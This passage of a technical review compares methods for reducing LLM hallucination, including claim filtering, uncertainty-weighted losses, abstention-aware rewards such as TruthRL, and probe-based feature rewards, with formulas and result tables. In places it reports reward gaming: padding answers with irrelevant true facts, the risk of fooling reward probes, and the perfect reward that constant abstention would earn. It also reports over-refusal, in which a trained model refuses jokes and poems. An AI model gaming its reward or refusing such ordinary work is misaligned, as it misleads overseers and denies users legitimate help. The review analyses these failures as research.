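Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, later applied all of FLAME, including its preference-optimization stage, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared the result with the same model before FLAME, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found no significant improvement. The share of supported claims in biographies was 35.1% before FLAME and 33.8% after. On SimpleQA, the model declined slightly more questions without getting more of them right. They trained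 each method only once, using LoRA and a smaller budget than the original, so fuller training might still bring a benefit.

The base model also fabricates, so training on self-written answers reinforces its errors. *Stick to What You Know* proposes Evidence Rewrite to address this. The base model answers a factual prompt and then expands its answer in a brainstorming step. GPT-4o mini splits the expanded answer into claims, checks each one against five Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little remains.

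### Testing each claim in a human answer

Other methods start from the human answer and estimate which of its claims the model knows. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, use the model's token probabilities. For each token $x$ in a claim, they collect the tokens the model considers most likely at that point. A second model sorts these into a set $M(x)$ that would preserve the meaning and a set $C(x)$ that would contradict it, and ignores the rest. With $P(v)$ as the probability of token $v$, the certainty of the token and the uncertainty $u$ of the whole claim are

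$$c(x) = \frac{\sum_{v \in M(x)} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in M(x)} P(v) + \sum_{v \in C(x)} P(v)}, \qquad u = 1 - \prod_{x} c(x).$$

Suppose the model gives "Whitby" a probability of 0.05 in "Harle died in Whitby" and gives other towns a total of 0.75. Then $c$ is 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06, and the claim's uncertainty is at least 0.94.

Wu and colleagues call a claim uncertain if its score is in the top quarter of the dataset. Their first method, UNITcut, removes these claims and has another model turn the rest into a fluent answer. The cutoff is arbitrary because it marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain regardless of how much the model knows.

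Recall Rewrite, the main proposal of *Stick to What You Know*, questions the model instead. The researchers applied it to 3,468 English prompts with human answers from Open Assistant, a public instruction dataset. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. These always stay.
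2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the original prompt.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. It rewrites the human answer without the claims that fail the test below, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

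For question $j$, let $e_j$ be the number of supporting answers and $d_j$ the number of contradicting ones. The claim counts as known if

$$\left|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\right| \ge 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\right| \le 2.$$

The first condition guards against questions that give the answer away, and the second allows for questions so vague that several answers fit. For Qwen 3 4B, 79.4% of the tested claims passed. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 answers became refusals. The whole procedure cost about $44.

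The test does not check whether a claim is true. One human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but the test rejected this claim because the base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The test can also give the wrong result. It rejected the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, although nine of the ten answers gave the right year, because the questions also asked for the city and three answers named a wrong one.

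### Keeping the doubtful claims

Removing claims makes answers less informative, so Wu and colleagues proposed a second method, UNITref. It keeps the human answer and adds a closing reflection that lists the uncertain claims. The reflection expresses confidence if there are no uncertain claims, and a general lack of confidence if there are more than ten.

Compared with ordinary SFT, UNITref did not significantly change how true or informative the answers were. Any benefit therefore has to come from the warnings, which were poor at picking out false claims. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Random flagging would score 50% on this measure, and the trained models scored between about 49% and 55%. Even with the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty scores, the score rarely exceeded 65%, because a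 model can be confident about a false claim or uncertain about a true one.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the answers unchanged and alter the training loss. Their data carry labels for the words that state facts and a risk score between 0 and 1 for each sentence, where a higher score means weaker support. A sentence also takes on the risk of any sentence it depends on. The model minimizes

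$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\left[-\log(1 - p_t)\right].$$

The sum covers the $N$ fact-bearing tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training answer. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ rewards a high $p_t$, while the added term penalizes it, so the model learns risky facts with less confidence. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk $r$ if the token is the model's top choice and would remain so if its probability fell to $(1-r)\,p_t$ and the other tokens shared the difference in proportion to their own probabilities. Otherwise, $\alpha_t$ is zero.

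Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.8 and its closest rival 0.1. At a risk of 0.5, the token would fall to 0.4 and the rival would rise to 0.3, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.7, the token would fall to 0.24 and the rival would rise to 0.38, so the penalty doesn't apply. The second check thus exempts some of the riskiest facts, including every fact with a risk of 1. The risk scores also describe how well supported a sentence is, not whether this particular model knows the fact.

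PRISM's measured gains over ordinary SFT are small, and Xu and colleagues give no scores for the base models. PRISM raised the average of three factual scores from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3 4B, other values of $\lambda$ gave averages between 73.7 and 74.1, so the half-point gain could easily be chance. None of the three tests measures recall from the model's own weights, since two supplied retrieved passages with each question and the third checked whether an answer agreed with a given text.

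### One biography under each method

Suppose a human answer in the training data reads, "Edmund Harle was an English engineer who designed bridges. He was born in 1821 and died in Whitby." The base model can recall two of the four claims, that Harle was English and that he designed bridges, but it usually says that he was born in 1830 and died in York. The table shows what each method would train the model on.

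| Method | Training answer | Treatment of the two unknown claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | The human answer | The model learns to state them |
| FLAME | "Edmund Harle was an English bridge designer. He was born in 1830 and died in York." | The model's own false versions replace them |
| Evidence Rewrite | "Edmund Harle was an English bridge designer." | The fact-check removes the model's false versions |
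| Recall Rewrite | "Edmund Harle was an English engineer who designed bridges." | The rewriter removes them because the model can't recall them |
| UNITcut | The same as for Recall Rewrite | The rewriter removes them if both uncertainty scores are in the top quarter |
| UNITref | The human answer, then "I am not sure about: 1. He was born in 1821. 2. He died in Whitby." | They stay, with a warning |
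| PRISM | The human answer | They stay, with a penalty on "1821" and "Whitby" if the second sentence counts as risky |

Evidence Rewrite would keep the claim even if the base model wrote "Whitby" by a lucky guess when it answered the prompt. Recall Rewrite is stricter. Suppose that, of the ten answers to the five questions about Harle's death, eight are "York" and two, to different questions, are "Whitby". Two questions have an answer that supports the claim, which is enough, but all five also have an answer that contradicts it, so the claim fails.

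PRISM would not affect "Whitby" at first, because its penalty applies only to the model's most probable answer, which is still "York". Ordinary training would have to make "Whitby" the most probable answer before the penalty could limit it. The model would still learn the new fact, but with less confidence.

### Fewer false claims and fewer answers

*Stick to What You Know* compares most of these methods on the same model and prompts. The researchers asked each tuned version of Qwen 3 4B for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, a collection whose topics range from finance to geography. The table shows how many prompts each model declined and the share of claims that the evidence supported. The number of claims per answer was calculated from the published totals.

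| Training method | Biographies declined | Claims per biography | Supported | WildHalu prompts declined | Claims per answer | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 28 | 36.0% | 2 | 21 | 76.6% |
| FLAME (supervised stage) | 6 | 30 | 34.0% | 6 | 22 | 73.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 22 | 45.1% | 0 | 20 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 18 | 42.3% | 1 | 20 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 18 | 56.2% | 55 | 16 | 84.2% |

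These gains are measured against ordinary SFT. There are no scores for the base model on these prompts, so part of each gain may come from avoiding a loss that ordinary SFT causes, as part of FLAME's gain did in the original experiments.

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but it declined to write half of the biographies. Its FActScore rose even more, from 34.1 to 76.4, because the researchers counted each refusal as a fully supported answer. The 252 refusals alone contribute about 50 of the 76.4 points. Most of the refusals were justified, since ordinary SFT answered 248 of the same prompts and fewer than 40% of the claims were true in 224 of those answers. On WildHalu, however, Recall Rewrite declined to describe the drug Lovenox, about which ordinary SFT made 21 claims, all true.

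A fairer test uses only the prompts that both models answered. For these biographies, Recall Rewrite cut false claims from 15.6 to 8.0 per answer and true ones from 14.7 to 10.3, so the supported share rose by about 8 points, from 49% to 56%. On WildHalu it rose from 79% to 84%. The improvement for biographies remains, but it is much smaller than the 20-point gain in the table, and recall fell because the model stated fewer true facts.

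Recall Rewrite led to more false claims than ordinary SFT on 78 WildHalu prompts, though it did better in individual cases. The model trained with ordinary SFT described Monocle3 as a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described it as software for analyzing RNA from single cells. The base model must have stored something about the program that ordinary SFT failed to bring out.

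UNITcut's result is arguably more impressive, because it made 5,043 supported claims across all the biographies, almost as many as ordinary SFT's 5,061, with about a third fewer false claims and hardly any refusals. Recall Rewrite's lead over UNITcut in biographies also seems to depend on the refusals in its training data. When the researchers kept only 100 refusals instead of 302, the model declined to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, a slightly smaller share than with UNITcut.

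Wu and colleagues found a larger gain over ordinary SFT when they trained models on long, human-written answers from specialist fields. Their method, UNITcut, raised the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies from 50.2% to 70.5%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share rose from 49.6% to 54.4%. A judge also rated how informative the answers were compared with a reference model's, ignoring whether they were true, on a scale where 50 means equally informative. Llama's score fell from 15.6 to 10.0 and Qwen's from 47.5 to 39.7, so some of the improvement came from saying less.

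Recall Rewrite had a similar effect on OLMo 3 7B. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same prompts, it raised the share of supported claims from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu. The model declined to write 120 biographies instead of 3, and its answers shrank from about 29 claims to 21. OLMo's official version, which also went through preference optimization and reinforcement learning on far more data, did better on biographies, with 51.8% of claims supported and more true claims in total, although it declined to write 229.

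### Whether known claims cause the difference

The methods differ in several ways, so the researchers ran a test that changed only which claims the training answers kept. They kept the prompts and 302 refusals the same and varied whether all, half or none of the knowledge-based claims in the other 1,777 answers were known.

| Known claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported, biographies | Supported, WildHalu |
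|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

This is the study's best evidence that unknown claims cause the harm. Making half of the claims unknown was about as bad as making all of them unknown. The number of claims per training answer also varied, from 16.5 in the first version to 12.6 in the last, but the last two versions scored almost the same even though they differed in length.

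The versions also differed in how often they refused, even though all of them trained on the same number of refusals. Kang and colleagues' explanation fits this difference well. When the other training answers contain only known facts, a refusal is the usual response to an unfamiliar question, and the model falls back on it. When those answers also state unknown facts, the model learns that it can respond to unfamiliar questions with details.

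### The cost of declining more often

UnknownBench tests whether a model declines the right questions. In the version used here, half of the questions are answerable. The other half can't be answered because they rest on a false premise or mention something invented. The first two columns give the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen 3 4B declined. The last two, calculated from the published precision and recall, give the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined.

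| Question set | Unanswerable, ordinary SFT | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, ordinary SFT | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with invented nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite led the model to refuse more of the unanswerable questions but roughly doubled the number of mistaken refusals. Overall accuracy fell by about 2 points on the first set and rose by 3 to 4 points on the last two. The model mostly became more cautious and improved only modestly at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

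General ability changed little compared with ordinary SFT. The average over tests of programming, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The drop in instruction following, from 57.5% to 54.3%, came entirely from 30 prompts that the model refused, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The model had learned to refuse these from the training data, where the rewriter had replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a statement that it did not have enough information.

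## Rewarding accuracy and admissions of ignorance

Recall Rewrite taught a model to refuse jokes because the training data fixed in advance which prompts got a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't require deciding this in advance, because it scores answers the model writes itself. The same scoring rule can favor answering where the model is usually right and "I don't know" where it is usually wrong. The reward supplies hardly any facts, since at most it shows the model which of its own answers was correct. The reward's effect on fabrication depends largely on how a wrong answer scores compared with an abstention.

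### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If $p$ is the chance that the model's best answer is right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy even if the model gives "York" only a 5% chance of being where Harle died. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

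Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An abstention still earns zero, and answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% sure gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should abstain. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would make answering pay from 67% upwards. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests such rules on open models, uses the correct value of 3.

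Other sets of scores create the same incentive. Multiplying every score by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses these scores as its reward. Adding $t$ to each of them gives the usual 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with partial credit of $t$ for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold. A single model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. If the threshold is hidden, the model has to use one level of caution, which will be wrong for some uses. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that no scoring rule gives a model an accurate estimate of $p$, so a model that is wrongly 90% sure of "York" will still say "York".

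For some facts, a reward can at best get the model to abstain. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should be expected to fabricate on at least 20% of birthdays.

### Preferring the more accurate answer

Early work on factuality rewards used preference optimization. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) compared a model's answers to the same prompt, estimated how truthful each answer's claims were, and trained the model to prefer the answer with the higher average score. The estimates came either from reference texts or from the model's own confidence, which requires no outside facts.

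Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may move. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

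Comparing whole answers is crude when the answers are long. For example, training can make a false date in the preferred biography more likely and a true birthplace in the rejected one less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore labels each sentence as true or false. The model learns only from the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one.

Preference pairs also come from an earlier version of the model and don't change as it improves. The main reward designs of 2025 and 2026 instead score new answers that the model generates throughout training.

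### Separating errors from abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the formula above. They compared this scheme with a binary reward that gives −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions.

Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares them with one another. An answer's advantage is

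$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model answers the question about Harle eight times, saying "York" seven times and "I don't know" once. Under the binary reward all eight answers score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. With a separate score for abstaining, "I don't know" has an advantage of about 2.6 and each "York" about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the model instead gives the correct answer, "Whitby", six times, "York" once and "I don't know" once, the abstention has an advantage of about −0.9, and the model becomes less likely to abstain. The same reward can therefore encourage or discourage abstaining, depending on how often the model is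 right.

Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on it and three others. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents, in percent. Abstentions and the last column were calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right / attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
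| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 25 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 37 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and reduced right answers by only about one percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with "I don't know" answers produced nearly as many abstentions but reduced right answers by 12 points. The SFT model was no more accurate on the questions it attempted than before training, so it had become more cautious without getting better at choosing which questions to answer. It also abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with 2.7% for TruthRL.

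The binary reward produced the most right answers, but part of that gain came from answering questions that the model had previously declined. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted did not improve. In Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

The paper's headline result comes from a test in which Llama could read retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Because the documents supplied facts, the rise in right answers is not evidence of better recall.

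Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, $a$. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > a$, or $p > (1+a)/2$. These results also come from the test with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

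The model became more cautious as the required confidence rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero because it gives the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones. That measure gives no credit for abstaining. If each abstention were worth half a point, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, about 51.6 points to 49.2.

The TruthRL paper also tested rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it didn't seem to know. It sampled 256 answers to each question before training and marked the question as unknown if none was right. This improved results with the binary reward but not with TruthRL's own reward, perhaps because the labels were fixed while the model kept changing.

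### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, common in mathematics and programming, usually gives no credit for abstaining. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects how often models decline to answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else.

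After training, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often. On one set of mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. In one example, a trained model assumed a number that the problem had left out and confidently solved the altered problem.

To counter this, Song and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to make solvable problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. In a manual check, about 87% of the altered problems were unsolvable as intended. They replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward.

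Three of the four models then declined 70% to 99% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets, compared with 9% or less after standard training. The fourth, a small model specialized in math, barely changed on math questions and needed a larger share of altered problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, and by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were altered, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

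The lesson carried over from mathematics to factual questions, but the evidence is one-sided. The factual test contained only questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored perfectly. Accuracy was tested only on mathematics. Recognizing that a question has no answer also differs from recognizing that one has forgotten an answer that exists, such as where Harle died.

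Models trained to reason can also make more false claims in long answers. In the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two such models with similar models from the same developers. On average over six tests, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% of QwQ-32B's were supported, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that developers rewarded mathematics and programming but neglected factual accuracy, though the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

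### Checking a whole answer against documents

Long answers such as biographies can't be graded against a single reference answer, so Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. During training, a search program picked the eight passages most relevant to each answer, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked the answer against them for contradictions. The answer earned 1 if the model found none and 0 if it found any.

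Training maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. This penalty matters more here than in most reinforcement learning, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns as much as a right answer. A model could get a perfect reward by always abstaining.

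For a single prompt, the best possible probabilities under this objective are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The probabilities of right answers and abstentions grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer, "Whitby", 30% of the time, says "I don't know" 10% of the time, and gives the wrong answer, "York", 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is very small, the ideal result is "Whitby" 75% of the time and "I don't know" 25%. On a question the model never gets right, abstaining is the only harmless response. This ideal applies to training prompts, where the reward shows which answers are false. On new questions, the model needs some internal sign of what it knows.

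The table compares this reward with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other entities. The short answers were to questions from PopQA, a factual question set, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The prompt for these questions allowed the model to abstain. The last column gives the AlpacaEval score for general quality.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | PopQA accuracy when forced to answer | AlpacaEval |
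|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 20.2% | 54.7 |
| SFT on its own most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 20.4% | 55.7 |
| DPO on more and less accurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 18.6% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 19.2% | 55.0 |
| Reward for supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 19.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 20.6% | 53.9 |

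The binary reward reduced false statements the most. A reward for general quality increased the share of false claims in long answers, even though the judge presumably gave lower scores for obvious mistakes. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's quality score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The binary reward changed which questions the model answered. It did not make the model recall more, since accuracy hardly changed when the model had to answer. On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

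The model was also selective within individual answers when it wrote biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model dropped about 16 false claims and almost no true ones. If it had cut claims at random to reach the same length, only about four correct claims would have remained.

This balance depended on safeguards as well as on the reward. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, training produced very short, uninformative answers that contained few errors but scored poorly on AlpacaEval. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%.

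### Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent short or evasive answers through the reward itself. Their judge, a faster version of VeriScore, splits an answer into $T$ checkable claims, searches the web, and counts the $F$ claims that the results support. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}).$$

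The first term measures precision, and the second rewards true claims, with less credit for each additional one. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer $y$ to the starting model's answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used SFT to teach it to write out its reasoning, and then applied GRPO. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. A win rate of 50% means the judge chose the trained model's answers as often as the original's.

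| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Supported claims | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
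| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper describes a reward for precision, relevance and detail, but its main model was trained with the weight on detail set to zero. The share of that model's claims that were supported rose by 23.1 points, and it made 23% more true claims. The extra 1 in $F/(T+1)$ may have helped, since it slightly favors longer answers. An answer with one claim, which is true, scores 0.5 for precision, while an answer with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.98.

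An answer can contain more true claims without being better. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. This explains how the version rewarded only for precision and detail could have the highest share of supported claims but the lowest win rate. Adding a reward for relevance reduced the problem, but the problem returned when detail was weighted heavily.

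The biography results are somewhat harder to explain by padding. The main model's share of supported claims rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and its number of true claims from 10.3 to 14.8, with a win rate of 59.8%. Unlike the binary retrieval-augmented reward, this training may therefore have helped the model recall more. Part of the benefit could come from reasoning before answering, which the original model did not do. No humans checked the claims, and the judges in training and testing worked in much the same way.

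### Turning internal signals into a reward

Checking every answer on the web is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's own activations instead. Their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), was developed at the interpretability company Goodfire and is based on the assumption that a model often has information about whether a claim is true but doesn't use it when writing.

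They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. The prompts cover biography, science, medicine, history, geography, citations, law and general subjects. The researchers kept 999 for testing. Gemma answered the prompts, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims in its answers and checked them by web search. Those labels served to train four probes on Gemma's activations:

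- A localization probe reads each token and marks where a checkable claim begins and ends.
- A classification probe reads the whole claim and estimates the chance that it is false.
- A correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction identifies the error and replaces it with a true claim.
- A retraction probe estimates whether a proposed retraction properly withdraws the false claim.

When the classification probe gives a claim more than a 70% chance of being false, the system prompts Gemma, in a separate context, to maintain, correct or retract the claim and to write a suitable remark. In one case, Gemma had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and corrected the number to seven. In another, it retracted its mention of a scientific study that did not exist.

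The correction or retraction probe then scores the remark. A copy of Gemma from before the training also scores the remark on whether it is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so an added constraint keeps the two at a ratio of 40 to 60. Training ran for 360 steps.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, not those of the model in training. Otherwise, the model might learn to get high scores by changing its activations while still writing poor corrections. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the model can raise its score only by changing what it writes. It could still learn wording that misleads the probes, but the researchers found no sign of this. After training, the probes selected good corrections about equally well using activations from the frozen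 copy or the trained model.

The facts that Gemini found on the web could reach Gemma only through these small probes, so the reward is poorly suited to teaching new facts. It mainly trains the model to act on distinctions its activations already contain. In a test without any training, the probes chose among up to 256 proposed remarks. With all 256, they picked successful remarks nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when asked to rate its own remarks in words.

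The researchers put the cost of scoring the first 300 training steps at about $3,800 and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations on LongFact++ is for the trained model together with its monitoring system. Every figure in the table is a percentage of the hallucinations that the untrained model produces without monitoring. In the last version, the system writes 32 remarks for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose one.

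| Version | Fewer false first statements after training | Fewer later errors after inserted remarks | False claims fixed directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, remarks inserted | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained, remarks not inserted | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained, remarks inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Trained, best of 32 remarks inserted | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

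Only the 10 points in the first column come from the trained model's own first statements. About 35 points come from placing corrections and retractions in the text while the model is still writing. The model no longer builds on an error once it is corrected, and the correction may also make the model more careful. The remaining 12.5 points are the net effect of fixing individual claims the model had already made.

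With the same monitoring and inserted remarks, the untrained model achieves a 30.9% reduction, more than half of the full result. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the study, gives the effect of the inserted remarks as 24.9 points instead of 25.9, but only 25.9 fits the total. Without the choice among 32 remarks, training adds about 26 points to the effect of monitoring alone. Ten of those points come from better first statements, nine from fewer later errors, and seven from more successful fixes.

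The 31.4% result for the trained model without inserted remarks is harder to reconcile with the full 58%. Subtracting the 35.4 points for inserted remarks would leave only about 23%. However, inserted remarks prevent many later errors, and errors that never occur don't need fixing. Without them, the system has more errors left to fix, and direct fixes contribute 21.3 points instead of 12.5. The success rate of those fixes is almost the same in both versions:

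$$\frac{21.3}{100 - 10.0} \approx 24\%, \qquad \frac{12.5}{100 - 10.0 - 35.4} \approx 23\%.$$

With inserted remarks, the probes detected only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The model corrected 22% of the detected false claims, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. A reader of the finished text would still see the false claim before its correction. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate.

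The 10% reduction is the figure to compare with the results for TruthRL and the binary retrieval-augmented reward, because those also describe a model working alone. It is much smaller, but RLFR rewarded only corrections and retractions, so the improvement in first statements was a side effect. This suggests that learning to repair false claims also made the model somewhat less likely to produce them.

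Shorter answers don't explain that improvement, since the model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. In a blind comparison on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time. Scores on most general tests barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data for the probes and graded the final answers, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what Gemini marks as false. The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

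## Telling a real reduction from a change of style

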